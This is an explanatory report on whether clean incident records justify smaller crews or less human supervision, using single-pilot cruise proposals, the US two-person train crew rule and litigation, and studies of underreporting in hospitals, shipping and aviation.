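# Using Incident Records to Justify Fewer Crew or Less Human Supervision

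## How a good safety record becomes an argument for fewer people

Railways, airlines and other operators of dangerous machinery record what goes wrong. When the record shows few or no incidents, people often use it to argue that the same work can be done with a smaller crew or less human oversight. Regulators have heard this argument about train crews and airline pilots. It is now also made about automated cars, in which a safety driver sits ready to take over, and about AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by, for example, running commands or using websites), whose actions a person may have to approve.

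A European proposal for long-haul flights illustrates the argument. Aircraft manufacturers want one pilot to fly the cruise, the long middle part of a flight, while the other sleeps. According to *European Regulators Prepare for Reduced Crew Operations* (2024), by ALPA, a North American pilots' union that opposes the idea, Airbus and Dassault Aviation took it to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost* dates this to 2017, while Travel Tomorrow, citing the agency, dates it to between 2019 and 2022.

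Both pilots would be at the controls for take-off and landing. Airbus was studying the use of a single pilot only in cruise, according to Aviación al Día's *European regulator rules out single pilot flying by 2030* (2023). This would still be a large change. EASA's *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)* explains that European rules require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet, and of any other commercial aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats. Pilots already fly alone for short periods, when a colleague goes to the toilet or takes a permitted nap of up to 45 minutes. The new solo periods would last 120 to 150 minutes, according to Rutten, Zon and Roelen's *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (2025). That study, done for EASA, could not show the arrangement to be as safe as two pilots. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)*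 (2026) lists the rulemaking task as on hold.

The manufacturers base their case mainly on automation, but the record of uneventful flights makes that case easy to believe. Most airliner accidents happen around take-off and landing. In between, the autopilot holds height and course for hours while two pilots watch instruments that rarely show anything unusual. One of them sometimes leaves their seat, and the aircraft still arrives safely. After years of such flights, people can reasonably ask whether the second pilot was needed.

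### The four premises

The general argument is that an operation with few recorded events would also be safe with fewer people. This conclusion depends on four premises.

1. The record contains the events that matter. If people and sensors miss dangerous situations, or nobody files them, the true rate of trouble is higher than the recorded one. A pilot who nods off for a minute and wakes up again may leave no entry anywhere.
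2. The exposure is large enough. Exposure is the amount of operation in which events could have happened, such as hours, miles, flights or actions. Rare accidents usually fail to appear in a short run, whatever the staffing, so a short clean run is weak evidence.
3. The future operation will resemble the recorded one. A rate from one kind of aircraft, route or procedure carries over to another only so far as the two are alike in the things that cause accidents.
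4. The people whom the proposal removes did not produce the good record. If they were catching errors, then taking them away changes the very rate that the argument relies on.

If all four hold, the conclusion follows: after the change, events should occur about as often as before, which was seldom.

The safeguards in the cruise proposal make the resemblance premise harder to defend. EASA would allow solo cruise only on specially certified aircraft, with automation that manages failures and detects an incapacitated pilot. It would also require more support from the operator's control centre, extra pilot qualifications and mental-health screening. An industry source quoted by Aviación al Día described an Airbus A350 with added automatic protection against fire and engine failure. Each of these measures may well make flying safer, but each also makes the new operation less like the flights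 in the record. The record is relevant if a proponent simply removes one pilot from today's flight, but then nothing replaces that pilot, whereas a redesigned flight relies on replacements that have little record of their own.

Pilots object most strongly to the premise about who produced the record. Critics in DW's *Would you fly with one pilot in the cockpit?* (2025) stress that the second pilot is there for redundancy, to cross-check the first and monitor complex systems. Twenty years without a cruise accident could mean that the second pilot had nothing to do, or that the second pilot pointed out a wrong entry every few weeks, the first pilot corrected it, and neither wrote a report because nothing had come of it. Another twenty years with two pilots aboard would not show which explanation is right. An analyst would need evidence about what the second pilot actually did or about flights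 without one.

### Events, exposure and rates

An accident is an event that causes death, injury or serious damage. A near miss is an event that could have become an accident but did not. Official definitions vary between countries and industries, often in how much damage counts as serious. The incident record is the collection of reports and recordings of accidents, near misses and lesser faults.

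In this report, a supervisor is anyone whose task includes noticing and correcting the errors of another person or a machine. The safety driver in an automated car is a supervisor, and so are two pilots who check each other's work.

An event rate is the number of events divided by the exposure. Suppose a group of airlines has flown 300,000 long flights, each with eight hours of cruise, and recorded six near misses in cruise. The exposure is 2.4 million cruise hours, so the rate is 6 / 2.4 = 2.5 near misses per million cruise hours. The rate per flight is two near misses per 100,000 flights. Both rates are correct, but the hourly one is the right one for a proposal about hours alone at the controls.

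Suppose one pilot was alone for ten minutes on each of those flights. That makes 50,000 solo hours, about 2% of the total. At the ordinary rate, we would expect 0.125 near misses in that time. If flying alone were four times as dangerous, we would expect 0.5, and the most likely count would still be zero. Nearly all of the 2.4 million hours are experience with two pilots. Only the 50,000 solo hours bear directly on the proposal, and they came in ten-minute pieces with the other pilot awake nearby.

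### The evidence that proponents offer

Accident databases are the most familiar kind of incident record. Regulators require operators to report accidents above some threshold of harm, and the reports accumulate over many years. These databases are good for counting severe outcomes, since a death or a wrecked train is hard to overlook. They are much less useful for measuring how often the same kind of operation ended well, because the hours or miles needed to calculate a rate usually come from a different source, which may not distinguish between crew sizes.

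In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced that it would stop issuing exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation jets certified for two. According to The National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026), the agency reviewed 18 years of accidents and concluded that these jets, with one pilot aboard, had about twice the accident rate of other Citations with one pilot aboard that meet the separate certification rules for smaller aeroplanes. The figure depends on assumptions, which the FAA called conservative, about how many pilots were on board. Because both groups had a single pilot, the comparison helps show which aircraft suit a lone pilot, but it does not measure what a second pilot would have added. The FAA also cited incomplete training records and falsified checks among people working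 under the exemptions, which meant that the records did not quite match how the jets were operated.

Voluntary near-miss reports come from the people involved. In the United States, for example, pilots can send confidential reports to a system that NASA runs. Of the written sources, these reports are the best on how a situation arose and who noticed it, and one of the few that may mention a colleague's timely correction. They are a poor basis for estimating how often near misses happen, because if the number of reports doubles in a year, the operation may have become more dangerous or staff may have become more willing to report.

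Flight data recorders, locomotive event recorders, car sensor logs and AI agents' command logs all run automatically, so they don't depend on anyone's willingness to report an event. They also record uneventful hours, so an analyst can get both the number of events and the amount of operation from one source. For example, an airline can count the flights in which an aircraft strayed from its assigned altitude and divide by its total number of flights. But these recordings cover only what engineers chose to measure. If one pilot says "check that altitude" and the other changes the setting in time, the flight data show only that the aircraft kept to the correct altitude.

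The last kind of evidence is the operational analysis, which studies tasks and workload rather than past events. An analyst lists what each crew member does, times the tasks or asks people to rate how busy they are, may repeat the exercise in a simulator, and then asks whether one person could do all the work. If both pilots' tasks in an hour of cruise take ten minutes in total, a single pilot seems to have time to spare. The observation behind this is sound, and Rutten and colleagues themselves note that cruise contains relatively long periods in which no pilot activity is expected.

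Such a study measures visible work well, under the conditions that the analyst chose. Time spent watching is harder to measure, and an average hides the minutes when many tasks arise at once. Most American freight trains, for comparison, run with a locomotive engineer, who drives, and a conductor. In *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, said that the engineer performs nearly all the actions that control the train's movement, while the conductor leads the crew, manages the train's cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with unusual situations such as mechanical problems. A study that counted control actions on an ordinary day would find the conductor close to idle, while a study of breakdowns would give a very different picture, even though both would be accurate about what they measured.

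### How crews shrank

Proponents can point out that crews have been shrinking for a long time. According to the Eleventh Circuit, the average American train crew fell from around five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s because new technology let railroads do without the others. More railroads have recently begun to run trains with one person.

Cockpit crews also shrank. Forbes BiH describes an airliner crew of the 1950s as a captain, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better voice radio made the radio operator unnecessary, and electronic navigation did the same for the navigator. The flight engineer, who managed the engines and other systems, remained until automatic monitoring took over much of the work and a US presidential task force accepted new two-pilot jets in 1981. Supporters of solo cruise see their proposal as the next step.

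Flying is far safer than it was in the 1950s, with fewer than half as many people in the cockpit, which is hard to reconcile with the view that removing a crew member always leads to more deaths. But engines, training, radar and weather forecasting all improved over the same decades, so the fall in accidents cannot show how smaller crews alone affected safety. The earlier reductions also removed specialists whose main tasks machines had largely taken over, and they left two pilots who could check each other. Solo cruise removes that check, though only for a couple of hours at a time.

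### Why the argument is worth making

Wages matter in these proposals, but not every proposal is just a trick to save them. Large American railroads complained in court that the Federal Railroad Administration, the regulator of railway safety, had ignored "substantial" labour costs when it required two-person crews. In aviation, the possible saving is on long flights, which now carry extra pilots so that the crew can rest in turns. EASA notes that solo cruise could allow longer flights with a crew of two. However, Rutten and colleagues expect no economic benefit unless regulators also relax the limits on pilots' flying hours, while airlines would have to pay for new equipment, procedures and training. Still, an operator that pays for a post with no safety value has less money for better brakes or more simulator time, and higher rail freight prices may move goods onto the roads.

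Staff shortages are a separate reason given for smaller crews. AviTrader presents the cruise proposal as a response to a shortage of pilots, and Forbes BiH reports that the pandemic made the shortage worse. When qualified people are scarce, a rule that requires two of them everywhere may lead to tired crews or cancelled services. Airbus focuses on rest, saying in The Independent's *Plans for planes to be flown with one pilot in cockpit* that new tools would let crews "better organise their presence" in the cockpit.

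A second person can also make things worse. People chat, and each may assume that the other is watching. Since 1981, a rule has banned non-essential conversation in American airline cockpits during take-off, landing and other flight at low altitude, because it can distract the crew.

Finally, crew members are at risk, so a smaller crew exposes fewer people to an accident. If an accident on a cargo aircraft kills everyone aboard, then with one pilot instead of two, the accident rate could double before more pilots died, leaving aside people on the ground. This reason matters for freight trains, cargo flights and test vehicles, but hardly at all for airliners. If an airliner with 300 passengers flies with two pilots instead of three, the number of people aboard falls from 303 to 302, not counting cabin crew, and a rise of about 0.3% in the accident rate would cancel the gain.

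## Setting the standard of proof in the American train crew dispute

People usually have to decide on crew size before they have good evidence, so they first need to settle which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. If the operator must show that the smaller crew is safe, the larger crew stays when evidence is weak, but if objectors must show that the smaller crew is dangerous, the operator can remove someone.

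Suppose the evidence on one-person trains is compatible with anything from 30% fewer accidents than two-person trains to three times as many. A regulator who asks the railroad to prove that safety is kept will refuse a proposal to run them, while one who asks the union to prove that safety is lost will allow it. Both have read the evidence correctly, but they disagree about the burden of proof, meaning which side has to persuade them. Better data would make this disagreement matter less. If the range ran from 30% fewer accidents to 5% fewer, both regulators would approve the proposal.

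The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US railway regulator, proposed a two-person minimum for train crews in 2016, dropped the proposal in 2019 and adopted a two-person rule in 2024. It had much the same evidence each time.

### The agency changes its mind twice

Before 2024, no federal regulation specifically set a minimum train crew size. Regulators took up the question after an oil train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013 and killed 47 people. According to the Eleventh Circuit, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) asked an advisory committee whether crew size affects safety, but the committee's working group could not agree on recommendations. In March 2016, the FRA still proposed requiring at least two crew members, with exceptions for operations it thought posed no significant risk.

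The agency admitted in that proposal that it had no "reliable or conclusive statistical data" on whether one-person crews were more or less safe. It had not collected enough information about crew size, and accident investigators did not usually discuss crew size. It relied instead on the Lac-Mégantic accident, a collision at Casselton, North Dakota, and six research reports on subjects such as teamwork, fatigue and the mental demands of a conductor's job.

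In May 2019 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) withdrew the proposal because its accident data "does not establish" that one-person operations are less safe. It now called the connection between the two accidents and crew size "tangential at best" and said it knew of no accident with a one-person crew that a second person could have prevented. FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA's two-person rail crew rule* (the court in fact rejected the challenge) reports that Ron Batory, then head of the FRA, thought industry information outweighed the anecdotes in public comments. He cited a study that the Association of American Railroads, which represents the big freight railroads, had commissioned from the consulting firm Oliver Wyman. The study found no concrete evidence that two-person trains were safer.

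In 2019 the FRA repeated its 2016 statement that it had no conclusive data, and said this was still true. In 2016 it had accepted that it could take a precaution despite this, but it now treated the lack of data as a reason not to.

The 2019 order dropped the FRA's proposal and also declared that states could not set their own minimum crew sizes. In 2021 another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, vacated the order, cancelling its legal effect. The judges had no doubt that the FRA could abandon its own proposal. But by blocking state laws as well, the agency had in effect authorised one-person trains nationwide, and the judges held that a lack of data could not justify that. They also faulted the FRA for not addressing the safety concerns that most commenters had raised, though they did not hold that the evidence supported a two-person rule.

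The FRA proposed a rule again in July 2022, explaining that in 2019 it had "overweighted a lack of safety data" and paid too little attention to the research. It received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5% of them in favour, and issued the final rule in April 2024.

In *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024), the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) still concedes that it has too little data to put a money value on the rule's benefits, and it argues mainly from how an accident could happen. If the only person aboard collapses and the locomotive has no device to stop the train, nobody can apply the emergency brake. The FRA thinks this kind of accident is more likely with a one-person crew, even if none has happened yet. That is plausible, but it supports an alerter about as well as it supports a second person. An alerter sounds an alarm when the engineer stops working the controls,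 then brakes the train if nobody responds. The agency's point about hand brakes is harder to answer with a device. Federal rules forbid a crew to rely on air brakes alone to hold an unattended train, and the FRA says that a lone engineer could not secure a train with hand brakes without breaking the rules.

The FRA also pointed out that between 2013 and 2022 the rate of accidents it attributes to human factors rose 41%, from 0.95 to 1.34 per million train miles, and that some freight trains grew to nearly three miles long. However, both sides in the later court case agreed that every mainline train of the largest (Class I) railroads still had at least two people aboard. Most of the extra accidents therefore probably happened to two-person crews, so the higher accident rate cannot show that one person would do worse. It may still be a reason to make any change slowly, which is mostly how the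 FRA used it.

### How the judges treated missing data

Six railroads and two trade groups challenged the rule, and on 11 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit upheld it by two votes to one. Judge Robin Rosenbaum wrote for the majority and Judge Elizabeth Branch dissented. In cases like this, American courts ask whether the agency considered the relevant issues and explained itself reasonably, and they defer heavily to its judgment. The ruling is therefore good evidence of what the FRA may lawfully do, but it is almost no evidence that two-person crews are safer, because the judges did not have to decide that question.

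The larger railroads argued that the statute lets the FRA make safety rules only "as necessary", and that a rule without evidence behind it is not necessary. The majority read the phrase as giving the agency discretion about when to act, not as setting a standard of evidence. In the majority's view, an agency doesn't need robust statistics and can rely on research, expert prediction and what people say at hearings. If the FRA had to be statistically certain, it would have to wait until enough one-person trains had crashed, and major rail accidents are rare but can be catastrophic. The majority also put a burden of proof on the railroads, noting that they had produced no evidence that a second person makes trains less safe, or that crew size makes no difference.

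The evidence that the majority accepted included personal testimony. One former engineer described a young child who stayed on the track despite the horn and bell. His conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive to give the child a visual warning, and the engineer credited him with saving the child's life.

Branch thought the FRA was speculating. She wrote that the research reports drew no link between crew size and accidents, and that the agency had said so itself in 2019. She added that it had not connected the longer trains, the human-factor accidents or the new technology to any concrete danger from one-person crews, or named a single accident that happened because a train had one person aboard instead of two. She accepted that regulators may act on predictions, but thought those predictions needed some logic and evidence.

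The judges also disagreed about the FRA's change of position. An American agency that reverses a policy has to acknowledge the reversal and give good reasons, which must be more detailed if its new findings of fact contradict the old ones. The majority held that there was no old policy to reverse, because the Ninth Circuit had cancelled the 2019 order. They added that, in any case, the FRA had sensibly reread the research after a court found fault with its first reading. Branch replied that the FRA itself had admitted changing its position, and that findings of fact do not disappear when an order loses its legal force.

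She then checked how recent the FRA's new evidence was. On longer trains, the FRA relied on a study from May 2019, the month of the withdrawal, with data from 2008 to 2017. On uncertainty about technology, it relied on a 2009 report that it had already considered and found insufficient. Only the accident figures extended past 2019. The dissent is convincing on this point, because the FRA mostly reweighed old evidence. But that does not make the 2019 assessment right, because the agency had treated a gap in its own data collection as a finding about trains.

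More practically, the railroads' allies suggested collecting the data first. In 2016 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, had recommended that the FRA's accident form record how many crew members were in the controlling cab. The existing form recorded only how many were on the train. The board wanted the FRA to use the new data to judge whether crew-size rules were adequate. Three commenters, including the Association of American Railroads, cited this recommendation when they objected to the rule. The majority answered that the board had never told the FRA to wait for the data before regulating. The FRA had also considered doing nothing, and had concluded that railroads could then cut crews in risky ways while it learned little about their precautions. Branch did not decide this argument because she would have struck down the rule on other grounds.

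One of those grounds was cost. The FRA put the rule's cost at $6.6 million over ten years and left out the wages of second crew members, reasoning that a railroad could avoid them by getting approval for one-person trains. Its 2016 estimate, which included wages, had been as high as $27.7 million. The majority found that wages made up only $2.01 million of the earlier figure after exceptions, so leaving them out explained less than a tenth of the drop. Branch objected that a railroad must pay the second person while it waits for a decision, and keep paying if approval is denied. She is right that someone bears a burden while the question stays open. Railroads pay wages for a post that may add nothing if they have the burden of proof, while crews and people near the tracks bear any extra risk if the objectors have it.

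The Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen (BLET), a union, praised the Trump administration for defending the rule. The Biden administration wrote the rule after the first Trump administration withdrew the earlier version. Curley (2026), in *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule*, reported on 25 September that railroad groups had asked the full court to rehear the case. The request still appeared to be pending in early October.

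### Whether a lack of evidence favours either side

The railroads told the court that the FRA has "no data suggesting that one-person crews are less safe". National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* puts it in much the same way: one-person crews have been operating safely, and no substantial data show that a mandatory second person is needed. (The group's foundation filed a brief on the railroads' side.)

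Failing to find a danger is evidence of safety only to the extent that the search would have found the danger if it existed. Suppose, for illustration, that we start with a 50% chance that one-person trains are more dangerous and a 50% chance that they are equally safe. A good comparison might detect a real difference 90% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time. It would then find nothing 95% of the time if the trains are equally safe and 10% of the time if they are not, so finding nothing would raise the probability of equal safety from 50% to about 90%. Now suppose the data are so poor that the comparison would detect a real difference only 10% of the time, with the same false alarm rate. It would find nothing 95% of the time if the trains are equally safe and 90% of the time if they are not, so finding nothing would raise the probability of equal safety only to about 51%.

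The American data look much more like the second case. Nearly all trains on the large railroads had two people aboard, the accident form did not record how many people were in the cab, and investigators seldom discussed crew size. The railroads are right that no data show one-person crews to be worse, but that is little evidence that they are as safe. The railroads do have some direct evidence, because a number of smaller railroads have run one-person trains for years, and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) said in 2019 that these had raised no serious safety concerns. It is unclear how far this experience applies to a three-mile train, since the FRA describes the smaller railroads' operations as generally less complex.

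Supporters of the rule can therefore reply that the data included too few one-person trains to show a difference. This is a good rebuttal, but it doesn't show that there is a difference. It would apply equally well to a proposal for a third crew member, because recent data can't show that two people are as safe as three either, yet hardly anyone in this dispute wants to go back to crews of three. Supporters need another reason to stop at two, and they can point out that going from two people to one removes the only other person on the train who could notice the engineer's mistake or take over if the engineer collapses.

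The value of that check is much less clear. The first-hand accounts show that a conductor sometimes prevents a death, but not how often. People with a rescue to describe also have more reason to write to a regulator than people whose conductor has never had to step in. Likewise, the 98.5% support figure reflects who chose to comment. Together, this evidence makes a decent case for caution until someone measures the effect. The FRA did not claim to know how many lives the rule would save.

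Under the precautionary position, however, a regulator that keeps two people on nearly every train because it lacks data on one-person trains will continue to lack that data. The FRA's rule partly addresses this by requiring railroads to report to the agency on the one-person trains they do run.

### The "as safe or safer" test

The 2024 rule allows one-person crews in some cases. A Class I railroad that wants them must apply to the FRA for special approval, and so must a smaller railroad that wants to start carrying certain hazardous materials with one person. The FRA will approve the plan if it finds the operation would be "as safe or safer" than with a two-person crew. This test requires at least an equivalent level of safety. The 2022 draft required only that a plan be "consistent with railroad safety". Under that wording, a one-person train could have been slightly less safe than a two-person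 train and still passed. The FRA said it changed the wording to give a clearer baseline.

An application has to cover 15 topics, such as the route, the top speed, the number of cars, and the miles and hours that a person will work alone. It also needs a risk assessment, in which the railroad lists the hazards of moving to a one-person crew, calculates and recalculates the risk from each, and states with supporting evidence that the operation will be as safe or safer once its precautions are fully in place. The FRA publishes the application, takes comments for 60 days, and normally decides within 120 days of receiving it. It can attach conditions to an approval. Approved railroads must submit safety and operating data every year.

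Smaller railroads have an easier route. They can keep a one-person operation that was at least two years old when the rule took effect in June 2024, even if it carries hazardous materials, and they can start new ones that do not. They must give the FRA written notice, fit an alerter, and adopt rules for communication and emergencies. Their emergency measures must still be as safe as having a second person, but they do not have to convince the FRA of this beforehand.

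The rule sets a different burden of proof depending on the railroad's size. A large railroad has to resolve doubts about safety before it acts, whereas with a small railroad it is mostly up to the FRA to notice a problem afterwards. The FRA justifies the easier route by pointing to small railroads' simpler operations. It still requires proof first when a small railroad wants to start carrying hazardous materials with one person, which is sensible because such cargo can make an accident much worse. Its trust in a two-year record, which it considers "a reasonable length", is harder to defend, because a small railroad runs so few trains that it would probably go two years without a serious accident even if its crews were a good deal less safe.

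Critics doubt that a large railroad can ever pass the test. The railroads told the court that it was "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice". Luczak's *USDOT Calls on Appeals Court to Reject Petitions* quotes another editor at the trade magazine Railway Age, who thought the rule made one-person operation "extremely difficult, if not impossible". The majority dismissed the railroads' complaint as unsupported, but the FRA told the court that it expects two-person crews to remain the general rule.

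The complaint has some statistical basis. Suppose the FRA required the upper bound on the accident rate for one-person trains, meaning the highest rate still compatible with their record at 95% confidence, to be no higher than the known rate for two-person trains. An upper bound of this kind lies above the true rate 95% of the time, so one-person trains that were exactly as safe as two-person trains would fail the test about 95% of the time, however many miles they ran. To pass reliably, they would have to be safer, or the regulator would have to allow a small margin. The FRA's actual test uses a risk assessment rather than a single statistical bound, so applications are not certain to fail. But a regulator who requires equal safety should decide in advance how close the accident rates must be.

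### Writing a claim that evidence can settle

The claim that one-person trains are safe is too vague to test against any record. Whoever judges a proposal can ask both sides to agree on five things before anyone looks at the data.

1. Which event to count. Derailments and collisions are the obvious choice, but some of what a second person does would never appear among them. One commenter on the 2024 rule described an ambulance that would have waited much longer at a crossing blocked by a stopped train if the conductor had not been there to help clear it. A count of train accidents leaves out that benefit entirely.
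2. Which rate to use. Accidents per million train miles go up if a railroad moves the same freight, with the same number of accidents, in fewer and longer trains. Accidents per ton of freight would not change. A proposal that also alters train length needs both figures.
3. What to compare it with. The best comparison is usually two-person trains on similar lines with similar loads, equipment and speeds. A national average mixes very different railways.
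4. How much worse is acceptable, and at what confidence. The margin may be zero, but then the new operation has to be really safer to have a good chance of passing.
5. Who bears the doubt. The parties should write down what happens if the evidence is inconclusive, who pays in the meantime, and what new data would reopen the question.

Suppose two-person trains on the lines in question have 1.34 human-factor accidents per million train miles, the national figure for 2022, and the parties accept a margin of 10%. To prove its claim, the railroad must show with 95% confidence that one-person trains with alerters will have a rate below 1.47, and the union must show with the same confidence that the rate will be above 1.47. If the record is compatible with any rate from 0.8 to 2.5, neither side has proved its claim, and the second person stays on the train if the parties agreed under the fifth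 heading that doubt counts against the railroad.

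## Checking which events the record misses

Once the parties have agreed which event to count, they need to know what share of those events gets into the record. The recording probability, r, is the chance that someone or something notices an event and enters it. If 100 near misses happen in a year and r is 20%, the record will contain about 20 and look just like the record of an operation that had only 20 and recorded them all.

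### How an event fails to become an entry

For an event to enter the record, someone must notice it, judge it reportable and report it, and then someone else must classify it correctly and keep the report. *Mapping accident reporting procedures in the maritime transportation sector* describes this process at sea as a chain from the ship's crew, through the owner, to the country that registers the ship. If anyone in the chain fails to pass the report on, it never reaches the authorities.

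Some events go unrecorded because nobody notices them, as when a pilot nods off for a minute. People notice others but decide that they don't need reporting. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) asked hospitals what had happened to the patient harm events that its reviewers had found. Only 14% had reached the hospitals' reporting systems, according to HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*. Staff had not considered 61% of the events reportable, and the other 25% were of a kind that they usually reported but had not reported this time.

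Classification can hide an event that someone did report. In March 2008 a Boeing 757 approaching Atlanta descended too early, because its flight computer had dropped an altitude limit when the crew changed the arrival route. On radar it merged with a departing aircraft 1,000 feet below. The controller's account, which appears in NASA's *Altitude Deviations* (2008), a set of 50 voluntary reports, adds that the FAA was filing such events as navigation anomalies and not as pilot deviations. If so, anyone who counted pilot deviations would have missed them. (This is one person's claim. As NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns, the agency does not verify the reports.)

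Those reports come from NASA's confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which also illustrates the last step, keeping reports. According to FAA's *Business Rules*, less than 20% of submitted reports enter the database. The programme passes reports about accidents to investigators without processing them, so searching the database for accidents would give a very misleading answer.

Modest losses at each step compound. If people notice 80% of near misses, consider half of those reportable, and report half of the reportable ones, and clerks file 90% of the reports correctly and keep them all, then the record captures r = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 18% of near misses.

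### How much goes missing

Hospitals provide some of the best measurements of r, because researchers can check the reports against patients' charts. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) used 5,375 patient records from 14 Dutch hospitals, in which nurses and doctors had already found 498 adverse events, meaning injuries that resulted from the care and not from the illness. The researchers looked for each event in staff incident reports, informal complaints, formal complaints and legal claims. They found 18 (3.6%), of which staff had reported 10.

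Staff had filed 353 incident reports about patients in the sample, but only 12 matched an adverse event that the reviewers had found. Many of the others may have described errors that did no harm, since the system was meant for those too. The researchers had to leave out anonymous reports, so the true share may be somewhat higher than 3.6%. But *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 review by Hibbert and colleagues that found a similar share, about 4%.

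The American figures are higher. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in 2025, repeated the exercise with patients who had left hospital in October 2018. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports 299 harm events among 770 patients. Hospitals replied about 266 of the events. Their systems had captured 94 of these, or 35%, and missed 49%, while the rest were unclear. Staff may not have become much more willing to report since 2012, when the figure was 14%, because the later study also counted other surveillance systems, and chart reviews and real-time monitoring had flagged most of the captured events.

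For ships there is no chart to check, so researchers compare databases kept by different organisations. Suppose a national register lists 60 accidents, a commercial database lists 50, and 30 appear in both. The register therefore includes 60% of the accidents in the database. If it also includes 60% of all accidents, there were 100 in total. The two lists together contain 80, so 20 accidents are in neither. This is the capture-recapture method, which biologists use to count animals. It assumes that being in one list doesn't make an accident more likely to be in the other. In reality, both lists will probably include a sinking and omit an engine failure, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low.

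Hassel, Asbjornslett and Hole (2011), in *Underreporting of maritime accidents to vessel accident databases*, applied several versions of this method, and one that allows for such dependence, to accidents from 2005 to 2009. They concluded that roughly half of all accidents went unreported. Their upper estimates of the share of accidents that each country's authorities recorded ranged from 14% to 74%.

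Dugan and Utne (2023), in *Evaluating differences between maritime accident databases*, compared three databases for larger commercial ships in American waters from 2014 to 2021. The US Coast Guard's database had 6,620 accidents. The commercial IHS Fairplay database contained 4.9% of these, and the International Maritime Organization's contained 0.4%. IHS had 35.7% of the accidents that the Coast Guard classed as serious but only 2.9% of the others. (The paper's breakdowns by type and by severity don't add up to quite the same total, so its smallest categories are best ignored.) The gap is partly due to differing definitions, because American law requires ships to report any loss of main propulsion, which other databases may not be meant to cover. Even so, someone who took IHS as a complete list would underestimate the number of minor accidents in these waters by a factor of more than 30.

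An assessor can't take a value of r for trains or aircraft from these studies. Even the effect of severity differed between them. Serious ship accidents were much more likely to be in the database, while the American hospitals were no better at capturing severe harm than temporary harm. The value of r is probably close to 100% for accidents that kill someone or wreck a train, but for near misses it could be almost anything, so the assessor has to measure it.

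### What near-miss reports can support

NASA warns that because people submit reports to it voluntarily, the number of reports about a problem cannot show how common the problem is. The agency receives several thousand reports of altitude deviations a year and says that these may be over half of all the deviations that occur, or "just a small fraction". One area may seem to have more near collisions than another only because its pilots like the reporting programme better. The count does give a minimum. If NASA has records of 881 separate deviations, at least about 881 happened. To get this minimum, NASA has to merge duplicate reports, since a captain and a first officer often report the same event.

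Trends have the same problem, because a change in the number of reports can reflect exposure or willingness to report as well as danger. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the programme received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. Reports increased because more people knew about the programme and could report online, not because flying had become 22 times as dangerous. In 2020 the annual total fell by 39%, from 107,879 to 65,656, but the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so there was less flying to report on. An assessor needs another source to tell these causes apart. For example, if reports of altitude deviations double while flight recorders show the same number of deviations per flight, reporting has improved.

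However, one report can be enough to reveal a hazard. After NASA passed on a warning about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles, the airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. The FAA likewise advises against using the reports for trends but considers them effective for finding hazards.

In a staffing case, the reports can help an assessor list the situations that a smaller crew would have to handle. One report in the altitude set concerns a business jet leaving Teterboro, New Jersey. The captain mistakenly followed a clearance meant for another aircraft with a similar call sign and began a steep climb from 2,000 feet. The first officer was looking down, resetting the transponder in turbulence. This is good evidence that a second pilot can miss an error when busy, but it doesn't show how often second pilots catch the same error. If the first officer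 had looked up in time, there would have been no deviation and probably no report.

### When the cut removes the reporter

A staffing cut often removes the person who would have reported an incident. People are less likely to notice their own mistakes than a colleague's, and they have more reason to keep quiet about the ones they do notice. The number of recorded incidents can therefore fall after a cut even as the actual number rises.

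Suppose a railway has 200 near misses a year with two-person crews. The engineer reports 10% of them and the conductor reports 25%, independently of each other. A near miss goes unrecorded only if neither reports it, so the share recorded is r = 1 − (0.90 × 0.75) = 32.5%. The railway then removes the conductors, and near misses rise by half.

| | Two-person crews | One-person crews |
|---|---|---|
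| True near misses per year | 200 | 300 |
| Recording probability | 32.5% | 10% |
| Expected entries in the record | 65 | 30 |

The railway could truthfully announce that recorded near misses had fallen by 54%, but the record would not return to its old level of 65 until actual near misses had more than tripled, from 200 to 650.

These numbers are an illustration, and the real effect could be smaller or larger. Lone operators sometimes report on themselves. NASA's altitude set includes a report from a pilot flying alone at night who lost control at 23,000 feet after an instrument failed, and recovered at 13,000 feet. On the other hand, the engineer's 10% comes from years when a conductor was present. Some engineers may have reported a lapse because the conductor had seen it anyway, and they may report less when alone.

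The smaller crew can also look worse than it is, because r may go up if the railway installs cameras and better event recorders when it removes the conductors. A fair comparison therefore uses events that both arrangements would record equally well, such as derailments or automatically logged speeding, though derailments are rare.

### Whether near misses and accidents keep a fixed ratio

Near misses appeal to analysts because there are so many of them. If the ratio of near misses to serious accidents were fixed, a railway could estimate its serious accident rate by counting near misses, without waiting for accidents.

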